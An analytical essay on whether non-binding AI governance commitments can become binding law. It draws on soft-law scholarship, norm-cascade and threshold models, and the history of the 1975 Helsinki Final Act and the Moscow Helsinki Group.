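# Norm cascades and the Helsinki effect as precedents for turning non-binding AI commitments into law

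## Non-binding promises and the argument that they harden

Lawyers use the term "soft law" for written international commitments that states or companies accept without making them legally binding. Most agreements between governments on artificial intelligence are of this kind. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at the AI summit in New Delhi that made no concrete commitment to regulate and pointed to voluntary initiatives, the newspaper Dawn reported. Critics say that such texts change nothing. Others reply that non-binding AI commitments can have real effects, as earlier non-binding texts did. In 1975 thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act, a non-binding agreement on security, cooperation and human rights, and dissidents in the Soviet bloc later used its promises to challenge their own governments. Other non-binding texts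 led to treaties.

### The terms

Soft law resembles a letter of intent, in which two firms write down the main points of a deal before they are ready to commit. Neither firm can sue the other over most of what the letter contains. Guzman and Meyer (2010) make this comparison in *International Soft Law*, but note that it fails because large firms seldom leave an important final deal in that form, whereas states routinely do.

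Hard law means legally binding rules in treaties or domestic law, such as a speed limit enforced by fines. A norm, following Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor. For example, people at a bus stop expect one another to queue, though no statute requires it. States may share a norm that nobody has written down, or sign a text that nobody expects anyone to follow.

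The content of a soft-law text hardens when it becomes legally binding in a treaty or in domestic law. In the same way, restaurants' requests that guests not smoke hardened when a legislature turned them into a ban.

Lawyers still argue about where soft law begins and ends. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, is drafting a definition of non-legally binding international agreements. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the current version as chair of the drafting committee. It covers written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law. The definition specifies international law because the committee accepts that the same agreement may have binding effects under a participant's domestic law. The committee also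 left out private entities, so a safety pledge by AI companies falls outside the Commission's topic, though writers on AI governance usually count such pledges as soft law.

Some scholars prefer a sliding scale to a yes-or-no test. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) defines fully hard law as precise, binding, and backed by a third party, such as a court, with authority to interpret it. Law gets softer as any of the three weakens. The yes-or-no test is more convenient for studying hardening because it gives a date on which a promise became binding. The scale is still useful because a treaty can be formally binding but so vague that its members don't have to change anything.

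### Why governments choose promises without legal force

For *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) collected more than 3,000 non-binding US agreements and interviewed officials who make them. One attraction of these agreements was their speed. An official at the Federal Trade Commission described the State Department's review as an exchange of emails that might end with advice to change "shall" to "intend to".

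Governments also chose non-binding agreements to avoid ratification. A formal US treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and presidents now seek it much less often. Bill Clinton's administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, while Barack Obama's sent about five. Obama's government kept both the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and its emissions pledge under the Paris climate agreement non-binding, mainly because it could not have got them through Congress. Guzman and Meyer think that scholars overrate this motive. Authoritarian rulers don't face a legislature that can block them, prime ministers in British-style systems usually control theirs, and even a US president has ways to bypass the Senate. But interviews by Bradley and colleagues suggest that the obstacle is more widespread. A US nuclear regulator told them that counterpart agencies in Canada, Australia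 and India can sign only non-binding arrangements on their own authority, and that a binding one can take years.

Uncertainty is another reason to prefer non-binding agreements. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency preferred them because Congress might cut the money needed to carry them out. Governments may also be unsure whether a rule that looks sensible today still will in five years. Guzman and Meyer argue that soft law lets a state depart from an outdated rule with milder consequences, and so push other states to revise it.

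Critics worry most that states choose non-binding agreements because they are easy to leave. Charles Lipson wrote in *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991) that states choose informal agreements partly to leave room to change or even renounce them. Guzman and Meyer give an economic reason why easy exit can suit all parties. When a firm breaks a contract, a court orders it to pay the other side. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation, but the injured state gains nothing from that loss. If violations are fairly likely, both sides may therefore do better with an agreement that carries smaller penalties.

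Non-binding promises are less credible than binding ones. When George W. Bush offered Vladimir Putin a non-binding deal on weapons reductions, Putin insisted on a binding one, partly to make sure the United States was committed.

These motives affect whether a non-binding text is likely to become binding. Doubt and mistrust can fade, which makes a binding agreement easier to accept later. US antitrust officials told Bradley and colleagues that they use non-binding memoranda to build trust, after which a binding agreement may follow. A government that wanted an easy exit has no such reason to change its mind, and a hostile legislature may stay hostile. The United States gives little sign that it is merely waiting for more information about AI. In New Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the country totally rejected global governance of AI, though his government endorsed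 a declaration full of voluntary frameworks. Brookings reads the endorsement as a possible opening to soft cooperation, which would fall well short of a treaty.

### The charge and the reply

Csernatoni argues in *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024) that AI summits are "pageantry" and that their symbolic declarations obscure the need for enforceable rules, while companies pick the guidelines they like. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), Amnesty International criticised the New Delhi summit on similar grounds, saying that voluntary pledges are no substitute for regulation that can prevent abuses and give victims a remedy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, has documented more than 1,300 AI policies worldwide, and GPPi, a Berlin think tank, describes the vast majority as non-binding.

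A more serious charge than weakness is that non-binding declarations reduce the pressure for binding rules, because governments that sign them can tell voters that they have acted. If that is true, the world would be better off without the declarations.

Defenders of soft law should concede that it is weaker than hard law. Guzman and Meyer, who argue that it is useful, accept the general view that it changes behaviour less, all else equal. The case for soft law is that all else is rarely equal. When a summit ends with a weak declaration, the realistic alternative was usually no text at all, and states will often accept more demanding content if it does not bind them. Once the text exists, campaigners can quote a government's own words back to it, and officials gain practice in applying it and learn which parts work. When a scandal or an election opens the way to legislation, drafters can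 start from that text.

Marco Pasqua applies the argument to AI in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, tracing requirements in the European Union's AI Act to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. Pasqua sees a similar path behind the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in 2024. The historical version of the argument relies on the Helsinki accords. Bradley and colleagues note that many people believe the accords were an important cause of the Soviet Union's fall.

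### Three claims that need different evidence

The reply runs together three claims:

- A non-binding text can change behaviour.
- The content of a non-binding text can later become binding.
- The content became binding because the non-binding text came first.

The claim about behaviour requires evidence that a promise caused a government's conduct, not only that the two matched. In *Hard vs. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack (2010) borrow the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, which means that conduct matches a rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the conduct. SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty that Jimmy Carter signed in 1979 and the United States never ratified, illustrates the difference. Guzman and Meyer report that both superpowers followed its terms voluntarily for several years, though Ronald Reagan disputed that the Soviets had done so and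 by 1985 was accusing Moscow of testing a missile that the treaty prohibited. Even in the years when both sides complied, each may have had no wish to build more than the limits allowed.

The claim that the content of a non-binding promise can later become law is the easiest to check, because it only requires comparing two texts and their dates. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was a non-binding statement of principles, and those principles are now in binding treaties.

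It is much harder to show that the soft text *caused* the binding one, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Public alarm about a danger can produce a declaration and then, ten years later, a treaty, even if the declaration contributed nothing to the treaty. To rule that out, a historian would want evidence that negotiators worked from the earlier text, that opponents gave way because they had already signed it, or that a comparable problem with no soft text led to no treaty. Pasqua's examples show that ideas moved from guidelines into law, but they do not establish causation, since the EU might have legislated on AI even without the 2019 guidelines.

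Helsinki bears mainly on the claim that non-binding promises change how governments behave. It may well show that a promise without legal force can cause trouble for a powerful government. But the Final Act never became a treaty, and even the permanent organisation that grew out of it, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, rests on non-binding agreements. Helsinki is therefore the wrong precedent for arguing that AI declarations will become law. The relevant precedents are non-binding texts that were followed by treaties.

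### Treaties and domestic law

A treaty is one of two places where a non-binding promise can harden into law. Because it binds states toward one another, it suits problems in which each government fears that its rivals will gain if it holds back. But it binds only the states that join, and a treaty on the most capable AI models would fail to achieve much of its purpose if a country that builds them stayed out.

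A legislature can turn a non-binding promise into domestic law without foreign consent, and that law applies directly to companies and is enforced through courts and fines. Sometimes the legislature need not vote on the promise at all. The Obama administration kept the Iran deal and the Paris emissions pledge non-binding, then carried out both with powers Congress had granted earlier, waiving sanctions on Iran and writing new regulations to cut emissions. The content of both commitments thus gained legal force inside the United States without a new treaty obligation. But a later government can reverse such measures by the same means.

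The number of non-binding promises that count as having hardened depends on whether the measure is national statutes or treaties. A declaration that inspires ten national statutes and no treaty would succeed only by the first measure. Those statutes may matter more than a treaty to AI companies, but they may do little to address governments' worries about a race between states.

### Why a list of successes proves little

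Several kinds of evidence bear on the three claims. Political scientists have theories of how norms spread. Archives and memoirs from the Soviet bloc help show whether Helsinki changed anything there. Case histories cover some non-binding texts that led to treaties and others that led to no binding law for decades. Researchers have also run experiments and statistical comparisons of many countries, and AI commitments now have a short record of their own.

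Advocates tend to cite only the non-binding texts that later hardened into law. An invented example shows the problem. Suppose states adopt 100 non-binding texts and ten harden. A researcher studies those ten, finds that energetic campaigners backed nine of them, and concludes that campaigners make such texts harden. But suppose campaigners also backed 81 of the 90 texts that did not harden. Then 10% of the texts with campaigners hardened (nine of 90), and so did 10% of the texts without them (one of ten). The campaigners made no difference, but the researcher could not have discovered this by studying only the ten texts that hardened.

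Adding failures to the list requires deciding what counts as a failure. Most of the 3,000 American agreements were never meant to become treaties. Many cover routine cooperation between agencies, and Abbott and Snidal argue that soft law is often preferable in its own right. Counting all these texts as failures would make hardening look misleadingly rare. The fairer comparison is with texts whose sponsors wanted a binding rule and did not get one, though sponsors are not always candid about what they want.

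A list of successes also leaves out the cases in which soft law worked against hard law. Shaffer and Pollack criticise earlier scholars for treating the two only as alternatives or as partners. They argue that states sometimes promote a soft text to weaken a binding rule they dislike, and their main example is the long dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. They expect soft and hard law to build on each other where powerful states agree, and to work against each other where those states are fighting over who will bear the burden.

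## Theories of how non-binding norms spread and gain force

Political scientists who study norms have proposed most of the possible explanations for why some non-binding texts became law and others did not. Their theories mainly explain why governments accept a standard, which is only part of the problem, because a government can accept a norm for decades without making it law.

### The norm life cycle

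Finnemore and Sikkink divided the career of a norm into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. Different actors, motives and methods dominate each stage.

Norms emerge when norm entrepreneurs, who may be people, organisations or states, campaign for others to adopt them. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Finnemore and Sikkink doubt that narrow self-interest explains why norm entrepreneurs campaign, and point to empathy, altruism and belief in the cause. Norm entrepreneurs work mainly by persuasion, often by describing a familiar practice in new language, and they need an organisation to work from. Some deliberately break existing standards of good conduct,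 as suffragettes did when they smashed the windows of government buildings.

In a norm cascade, a norm spreads rapidly because each adoption makes the next more likely. Governments that already accept the norm press others to follow, using praise, public criticism and sometimes sanctions or rewards. International organisations and campaigners also press them. After the first Geneva Convention, for example, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers and publicised violations. A government with no domestic movement behind the norm may still adopt it to look legitimate, to fit in with its peers, or because its leaders want others to think well of them. Legitimacy abroad can also help a government at home, since citizens judge it partly by what people in other countries think of it.

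At the internalisation stage, people follow the norm out of habit and no longer argue about it. Few people now debate whether women should vote, for example. Professional training helps, because doctors, soldiers and lawyers absorb their profession's norms along with its skills. García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, considers the life cycle model a powerful tool but finds its account of internalisation problematic, and draws instead on a theory centred on disputes over norms.

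Norms can become law at different points in a cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink expect that most norms must become part of international rules or organisations before they can spread quickly, because written rules make clear what counts as a violation. Yet women's suffrage spread just as well in places without such rules. A treaty that follows a declaration may therefore be a result of the cascade or one of its causes.

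The content of a norm may matter as much as the campaign for it. Keck and Sikkink argued that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm with an obvious cause, or promise legal equality. That would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a temperance campaign, run by many of the same people, did not. Richard Price, who studied the ban on chemical weapons, was unconvinced by such explanations. Chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that remain legal, and Price gave more weight to their association with poison, which was already taboo.

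### How well founded is the one-third figure?

A norm reaches its tipping point when enough states have adopted it that it spreads without its original campaigners having to win over each new adopter. Finnemore and Sikkink proposed that norms rarely tip before about a third of all states have adopted them. They added that it matters which states adopt a norm, because some are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without their support. France and Britain may well have been critical to the landmine ban because they made landmines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not.

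The best evidence for the one-third figure comes from women's suffrage. From the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states, about a third of those then in existence, to give women the vote. Some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. The pace rose from one country every four years to more than two a year. Finnemore and Sikkink's other case is the landmine ban, which about 60 states supported by May 1997, shortly before a rush to join the treaty. (Their statement that 124 states ratified it that December must refer to signatures, since the treaty had only just opened for signing.)

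Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and neither involves a norm that stalled after reaching a third of states. The authors called the hypothesis tentative and said nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will.

The suffrage evidence is stronger for a change in how the norm spread than for a particular fraction. In *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (1997), Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan studied 133 countries between 1890 and 1990 and found that national politics became less important over the century and international influences more important. But some of those influences had little to do with imitation. In *Women & the Vote* (2020), Teele calculates that a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage in 28% of the countries that granted it. In another 44%, women gained the vote gradually, after some men had it, and Teele argues that this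 depended on politicians' electoral calculations. These percentages show that a steep adoption curve can have causes other than a cascade, but because they cover the whole history of suffrage, they don't show how much of the surge after 1930 was a true cascade.

Finnemore and Sikkink also suggested that the number of ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force might serve as a proxy for the tipping point. That seems doubtful, because negotiators choose the number in advance and it varies widely between treaties.

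### The arithmetic of a cascade

A model from sociology shows why a universal tipping point is unlikely. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined a crowd that might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must join before that person will. An instigator with a threshold of 0 riots unprompted, while a cautious person may wait until 80 others are rioting. The same reasoning applies to states deciding whether to accept a norm, if the choice is yes or no and what each state gains or loses depends on how many others accept.

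Let F(x) be the share of actors whose thresholds are x or lower, meaning they adopt once a share x of all actors has done so. If 60% of states have adopted the norm this year, F(60%) will have adopted it next year. Adoption grows as long as F(x) is larger than x and settles where F(x) = x.

Suppose 100 states have thresholds running from 0 to 99, one state at each. The state with a threshold of 0 adopts alone. That leads the state with a threshold of 1 to adopt, those two lead the state with a threshold of 2 to adopt, and so on until all 100 have adopted. In symbols, F(0%) = 1%, F(1%) = 2%, and F(x) does not equal x until x reaches 100%.

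If one state's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first state still adopts, but no state is willing to be second. Two states will now adopt only after two others have. Since F(1%) = 1%, adoption stops at one state.

The average threshold in the two groups is almost identical, yet everybody adopts in one group and almost nobody does in the other. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what the group does. If only one government signs a declaration, the other 99 did not necessarily oppose it, and if all 100 sign, they did not necessarily all believe in the text.

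The tipping point depends on how thresholds are distributed among states. Suppose they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two-thirds of states have thresholds within 10 points of the average. The equation F(x) = x then has a solution near zero, where adoption stalls, and a higher one that campaigners must push adoption past before the rest follow. That higher solution is about 14 states out of 100 if the average threshold is 25, and about 37 if the average is 40. The tipping point could therefore be well below a third of states, or above it.

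Small changes in how much actors' thresholds vary can remove the barrier to wider adoption. With an average threshold of 25, Granovetter found that adoption stopped at about six of 100 actors or fewer until the standard deviation of the thresholds reached roughly 12.2, and then jumped to nearly 100.

A critical state that never adopts a norm can do two kinds of damage. Suppose that, in the original example of 100 states, the one with a threshold of 99 is critical and refuses under all circumstances. The other 99 still adopt, so the cascade looks almost complete even though the norm cannot achieve its purpose. The refusal may also keep other states out. If the 30 states with thresholds from 69 to 98 won't adopt without the critical state, adoption stops at 69 states, which is well past the one-third mark but still doesn't include the critical state.

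Real governments don't follow thresholds this strictly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated actors who sometimes, by chance, adopt before reaching their threshold or drop out after reaching it. With an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, about a quarter of groups of 100 reached nearly full adoption when actors followed their thresholds strictly, and the others failed. With a little randomness, practically all of them reached full adoption within 25 rounds, because chance adopters filled the gaps between thresholds. Outcomes in groups of ten remained very unpredictable. By this logic, a norm open to nearly 200 governments could survive a missing second adopter, but a norm that depends on a handful of powerful states might not.

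Granovetter's article contained no empirical test, and nobody can look up a government's threshold. Laboratory experiments have since tested for tipping points. For historical cases, the model is mainly useful as a warning against explaining a norm's success or failure by the average level of enthusiasm for it.

### Pressure on governments that have already promised

Counting adopters helps little when a government signs a promise and ignores it. Keck and Sikkink's book *Activists beyond Borders* (1998) describes one way around such a government, called the boomerang pattern. As E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises it, activists whose own government blocks them turn to organisations abroad, which rally foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on the activists' government. The pressure may include linkage, which makes something that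 government wants, such as trade or arms control, depend on its keeping a promise.

Risse, Ropp and Sikkink built the boomerang into a longer "spiral model" of human rights change in 1999. Risse and Ropp, in *Introduction and overview*, later set out its five phases:

1. **Repression.** The government suppresses its opponents, and so little information gets out that critics cannot build a case against it.
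2. **Denial.** Foreign campaigners gather enough evidence to accuse the government, which rejects the norm and resents the interference. By replying at all, it has begun to argue about its conduct with outsiders.
3. **Tactical concessions.** To relieve the pressure, the government frees a few prisoners or signs an agreement that it expects to cost little. Domestic groups use the opening to organise, and the government must either concede more or crack down hard.
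4. **Prescriptive status.** The government accepts the norm as valid. It ratifies treaties, changes domestic law and sets up human rights institutions.
5. **Rule-consistent behaviour.** Domestic supporters of the norm, with help from abroad, defeat its opponents, and conduct changes for good.

Commitments harden into law in the fourth phase, after the government has made promises that it thought would have few consequences. Some of those early promises may be treaties, but a non-binding text also works if domestic groups can quote it and organise around it.

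The researchers tested the model on countries where human rights had improved, including Chile, South Africa and the Philippines, and on harder cases such as Guatemala, Kenya and Indonesia. The harder cases make their evidence stronger than a list of successes would be. But the successes also included Poland and Czechoslovakia, so the Soviet bloc is not an independent test of the model, which is partly based on it.

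Risse and Ropp also identified weaknesses in the original model. It did not specify when a government would move from commitment to compliance. It assumed that governments could enforce their decisions throughout their territory, and it neglected powerful violators such as China and the United States. It also relied on a core of democracies to press other states to comply, and did not explain what would happen if those democracies broke the norm themselves. The model may therefore not apply to great powers, even if it holds for small states that depend on foreign approval.

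Norms can also spread and gain force through argument among governments that claim the same values. In *The Community Trap*, Schimmelfennig asked why the European Union opened its accession process to ten Central and Eastern European countries in March 1998. He argues that theories based on national interests explain most of what the member states wanted and much of how they bargained, but not why they opened accession talks. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement* notes that western leaders had preferred to offer only trade through association agreements.

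Schimmelfennig's explanation begins with "rhetorical action", the strategic use of a community's declared values to win an argument. Supporters of enlargement reminded reluctant members that the EU presented itself as a union of liberal democracies. The opponents had endorsed the same values and could not publicly oppose enlargement without looking like hypocrites, so they gave way. This process, called rhetorical entrapment, works even on politicians who don't believe what they have said, as long as they care about their reputation with an audience that does. It has little effect on a government that has no such audience or can win votes by defying it.

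### Soft law as a first step

None of these mechanisms explains why a government would replace a promise with a binding rule. Abbott and Snidal come closer, arguing that hard law is difficult to agree on because states must negotiate details, give up some control and commit themselves before they know how a rule will work. Soft law lets them start with a smaller commitment. It also helps states with different time horizons or unequal power compromise.

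Their view of law as a scale allows for gradual hardening, since states can strengthen one element at a time. In a hypothetical case, governments sign a declaration promising "appropriate" safety tests for a new chemical. After some years of practice, they might agree on which tests are appropriate. A treaty could then make those tests compulsory, and a later protocol could let a tribunal settle disputes about them. Governments would know more about the costs at each step than at the one before.

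The argument is most convincing when ignorance was the original obstacle to a treaty, and Abbott and Snidal do not claim that every non-binding text will become one. Anyone applying the theory therefore needs to state in advance which texts they expect to become binding.

### Substitutes, resistance and decay

Soft law can also obstruct hard law. A declaration may serve as a substitute for a statute, and Shaffer and Pollack describe a more active rivalry between the two kinds of law. In their example of genetically modified food, the United States and the EU each favoured the international bodies whose rules suited them. Agreement became harder to reach in the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes voluntary food standards, once World Trade Organization law gave those standards weight in trade disputes. Governments bargained over the voluntary standards as if they were binding, because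 the standards might be used against them. If Shaffer and Pollack are right, tying soft law more closely to hard law can make soft law harder to agree on.

Opposition may also come from campaigners who defend an existing norm. In 2016, Alan Bloomfield called them "antipreneurs" and argued that they usually have the advantage, because the burden of proof falls on those who want change. Many international bodies also decide by consensus, so a few determined opponents can block or dilute a text. Finnemore and Sikkink had already written that new norms must compete with established ones, and Bloomfield added that strategists defend the established ones too. Historians who follow only the reformers will miss these strategists and may blame the reformers for a defeat that their opponents organised.

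Even an established norm may not last. Ryder McKeown added a stage of "norm regress" to the life cycle, using American policy on torture after 2001 as the example. Duck of Minerva's *Death to Norms* (2012) recounts that McKeown accused earlier researchers of a "nice norm bias" that made them overlook the possibility of reversal. The torture case is less clear-cut than the term "regress" suggests, because US officials mostly argued that their methods did not amount to torture, and Finnemore and Sikkink see the need for such a justification as a sign that a norm still exists. The norm restrained conduct less than before, but few governments were prepared to reject it openly.

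Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012), traced decay to violations that go unpunished. Other states see that violators face few consequences and begin to break the norm themselves. The threshold model can illustrate this reverse cascade. Suppose all 100 states in the original example have adopted a norm, and each will leave if the number of other members falls below its threshold. If the state with a threshold of 50 quits for good, the state with a threshold of 99 has only 98 other members left and leaves too. The state with a threshold of 98 follows, and departures continue until 50 members remain. Real withdrawals are probably slower, because leaving is politically difficult and officials have habits and laws to undo. This delay is one practical reason to write a norm into domestic law.

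### What history could refute

Several of these theories are hard to test because they allow for almost any outcome. The spiral model allows for both further concessions and a crackdown in its third phase, and the life cycle allows for a norm to stall. Researchers can test these theories only by identifying the critical states, the audience or the opponents before looking at the outcome. The table lists predictions specific enough to be proved wrong.

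| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norm life cycle | Adoption speeds up after about a third of states, including critical ones, have joined, and then needs little domestic pressure. | Many norms stall after passing that point, or take off well before it. |
| Threshold model | Governments adopt partly because others have done so. | Governments adopt at the same time because of a shared shock, without regard to one another. |
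| Boomerang | Local activists win more when foreign allies press their government. | Concessions came before the foreign pressure, or were as common without it. |
| Spiral model | Cheap promises help domestic groups organise, and binding commitments come before lasting compliance. | Governments make such promises for decades while their opponents grow no stronger. |
| Rhetorical entrapment | Opponents give way in public although their interests have not changed. | Private records show that a side payment or a change of interest persuaded them. |
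| Soft law as a first step | Texts harden as uncertainty falls, and more often than similar problems without a soft text produce binding rules. | Binding rules are just as common where no soft text came first. |
| Substitution and rivalry | Demand for binding rules drops after a declaration, or states use soft texts to weaken hard law when they disagree over who should bear the costs. | Demand rises after declarations, and soft texts harden despite such disagreements. |
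| Organised resistance | Norms with well-placed opponents fail more often than equally popular norms without them. | The opponents' strength makes no difference to the outcome. |
| Norm decay | Unpunished violations lead other states to violate the norm or leave. | Prominent states break the norm repeatedly and the rest continue to comply. |

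## The Helsinki record: the 1975 agreement, its monitors and its review meetings

The boomerang and spiral models both allow for a government that makes a promise because it expects few bad consequences from doing so. The Soviet government did this in Helsinki on 1 August 1975, and in return it got a conference it had wanted for two decades.

### What Moscow wanted and what the West asked for

Hotta (2026), in *Towards a Pan-European Security*, traces the idea to February 1954, when the Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov proposed a collective security treaty for all of Europe. The Soviet government was trying to keep West Germany from rearming, but it failed, and West Germany joined NATO, the western military alliance, the following year. When the Soviet Union and its allies in the Warsaw Pact again called for a conference in March 1969, they asked for less. They wanted western governments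 to accept Europe's post-war borders and political systems and promise not to change them by force. They also dropped earlier conditions that the West could not accept, such as excluding the United States. Soviet leaders planned a short agenda of a declaration against the use of force and more trade and economic cooperation.

Moscow's allies had aims of their own. In the diplomatic papers that Bürgisser and Zala collected in *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE*, Polish officials call the conference "a convenient tool" for winning recognition of Poland's western border and of East Germany. Romania hoped that a text about sovereignty would help protect it from Moscow.

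Western European governments were wary, but they saw a chance to ask for concessions. West Germany's foreign ministry decided in 1972 that contact between ordinary people in East and West and freer exchange of information would be the clearest visible test of better relations. Canada had a similar list, including reuniting divided families and letting citizens of different countries marry. Polish officials warned that the West would use freer movement of people and ideas for "ideological infiltration".

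The West could bargain for these things because Moscow was in more of a hurry. NATO briefed member governments to make concessions only in return for equivalent ones. Preparatory talks began near Helsinki in November 1972, and western delegations refused to set a date for the conference until they were satisfied with the results of the talks. Decisions also required consensus, so every state had a veto. The British ambassador, Thomas Elliott, reported that the Soviet delegation could count on regular support from only six others. He enjoyed watching the Soviet delegates defend their country's domestic policy in front of their allies when Liechtenstein criticised it.

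By June 1973 the diplomats had sorted the agenda into groups of topics called baskets. The first dealt with security and the principles of relations between states, the second with the economy, the third with human contacts, information, culture and education, and the fourth with what would happen after the conference. Badalassi describes the third basket as concrete measures that complemented the first basket's principles, which included respect for human rights. The delegations treated the baskets as one package, so the Soviet government could not accept the language on borders without accepting the rest.

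Moscow's reasons for making these concessions are unclear. West Germany had already accepted Poland's western border in a 1970 treaty and normalised its relations with East Germany in 1972. Hotta concludes that the Soviet Union had largely achieved its original aims by other means, and that historians still can't fully explain why it insisted on a summit.

### Why few people expected much

The American government was nearly indifferent to the negotiations. On 15 August 1974, in the first week of Gerald Ford's presidency, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger briefed Ford on them. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974) records him saying that "we never wanted it but we went along with the Europeans". He called the dispute over freedom of movement "meaningless" and a "grandstand play to the left", and added that the text had no provision for implementation. According to the State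 Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXIX*, Kissinger asked "Is the CSCE business?" in January 1975, when the British foreign secretary, James Callaghan, suggested that they get down to business and start with the CSCE.

Other American officials, in a paper in the same *Foreign Relations* volume, predicted that Congress and the public would take considerable interest in the third basket's text on reuniting families.

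The press was hostile when the leaders signed the Final Act. The historian Floribert Baudet recounts that the *New York Times* called it a sell-out, because the West had sanctioned the division of Europe and got nothing legally binding in return. André Fontaine of *Le Monde* called it a "diplomatic gadget which no one will read". Some of the negotiators also thought little of it. In July 1975 a young British diplomat, Roy Reeve, wrote a parody called the "Ultimate Act", in which the participating states announce that they are committed to nothing.

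According to a retrospective in Russia in Global Affairs, Soviet leaders regarded the third basket and human rights as secondary. That suggests they found the promise easy to make, but Kissinger told Ford that freedom of movement was the main obstacle to agreement, and Soviet negotiators would hardly have resisted for so long over something they thought harmless. They probably thought they could control the consequences.

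### What the signatories promised

The CSCE's *Final Act* (1975) opens with ten principles. Under Principle III, the signatories regard one another's frontiers as inviolable, which was the Soviet government's main goal. This commitment was still weaker than the Soviets wanted, because Principle I allows states to change frontiers peacefully and by agreement.

Principle VII commits the signatories to respect human rights, "including the freedom of thought, conscience, religion or belief". It also confirms "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights". Soviet dissidents later relied on that clause because it could be read as permission for their activities. Anyone who objected could cite Principle VI, in which the same governments promised not to intervene in one another's internal affairs.

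In the third basket the language is less lofty and much easier to check. On reuniting families, for example, the signatories promised to:

- deal with applications "in a positive and humanitarian spirit" and as quickly as possible;
- keep the fees moderate;
- reconsider refused applications at reasonably short intervals, and charge again only if they granted them;
- leave the applicant's rights and obligations unchanged, so that asking to leave would not itself be grounds for punishment.

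The signatories made similar promises on family visits and on marriages between citizens of different states. They also agreed to put foreign newspapers on sale in more places, to consider journalists' visa requests within a reasonable time, and to tell any journalist they expelled the reason. Because these promises were specific, a citizen whose application had gone unanswered for three years could see, without any theory of human rights, that the government had broken its word.

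The drafters also left loopholes. Governments would take "measures which they consider appropriate", and many provisions only state intentions. The United States wanted a ban on jamming foreign radio stations, but the signatories only noted that broadcasting had expanded and expressed the hope that it would continue to expand.

A clause near the end of the Final Act kept it outside treaty law. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the United Nations, and a state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN body. The signatories asked Finland to send the Final Act to the UN Secretary-General for circulation, but described it as "not eligible for registration under Article 102". Principle X similarly distinguishes states' legal obligations, which they were to fulfil "in good faith", from the provisions of the Final Act, which they would "pay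 due regard to and implement".

Some of the promises nevertheless had a binding counterpart. Principle VII includes a promise by states to fulfil any obligations they had under the International Covenants on Human Rights, two UN treaties that the Soviet Union had ratified in 1973. Helsinki is not a pure case of soft law, because its monitors could often cite both a non-binding promise and a binding one for the same right. But few Soviet citizens knew of the human rights treaties their government had signed, and fewer could get a copy.

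Two short provisions dealt with that problem and with Kissinger's complaint about implementation. Each state would publish the Final Act, "disseminate it and make it known as widely as possible". Representatives of all the signatories would meet in Belgrade in 1977 for a "thorough exchange of views" on how they had carried it out, and would have to decide there whether to meet again.

### From newspapers to monitors

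The Soviet government kept its promise to publish the Final Act because it was proud of the text. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, looked forward to the public learning that the world had accepted the post-war borders. Spencer Oliver, who later ran the staff of the American monitoring commission, recalls in Němcová's *CSCE Testimonies* (2013) that newspapers in every Warsaw Pact country printed the Final Act. Millions of people could now read what their governments had promised about travel, marriage and belief.

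In December 1975 Yuri Andropov, chairman of the KGB, the Soviet security police, reported to the Politburo on dissent after Helsinki. According to the National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016), the state held 860 political prisoners and had subjected 63,108 people to "prophylactic treatment" between 1971 and 1974. Andropov thought that "hostile elements" numbered in the hundreds of thousands, and he concluded that the authorities would have to go on jailing dissidents whatever foreigners thought. The first Helsinki group was not formed until five months later, so the decision to repress was not a response to the monitors.

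On 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov announced the formation of the Moscow Helsinki Group, with 11 founding members, to foreign journalists in the apartment of Andrei Sakharov, the best-known Soviet dissident. Orlov drew on about fifteen years of dissent and deliberately brought together people with different causes, including Jews whom the government refused to let emigrate, national minorities and religious believers. Each could point to a clause in the Final Act that the state was breaking.

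Western radio stations broadcast news of the group's founding into the Soviet Union, and listeners brought complaints to its members by letter or in person in Moscow. Members checked each complaint where they could, then wrote a report that described the case, named the promises and laws violated, and called on the other signatories to act. The group planned to make 35 copies of each report and send them by registered mail, one to Brezhnev and the others to the signatories' embassies in Moscow. Foreign correspondents also received the reports, and typed copies passed from hand to hand inside the country. The group produced 195 reports in a little over six years.

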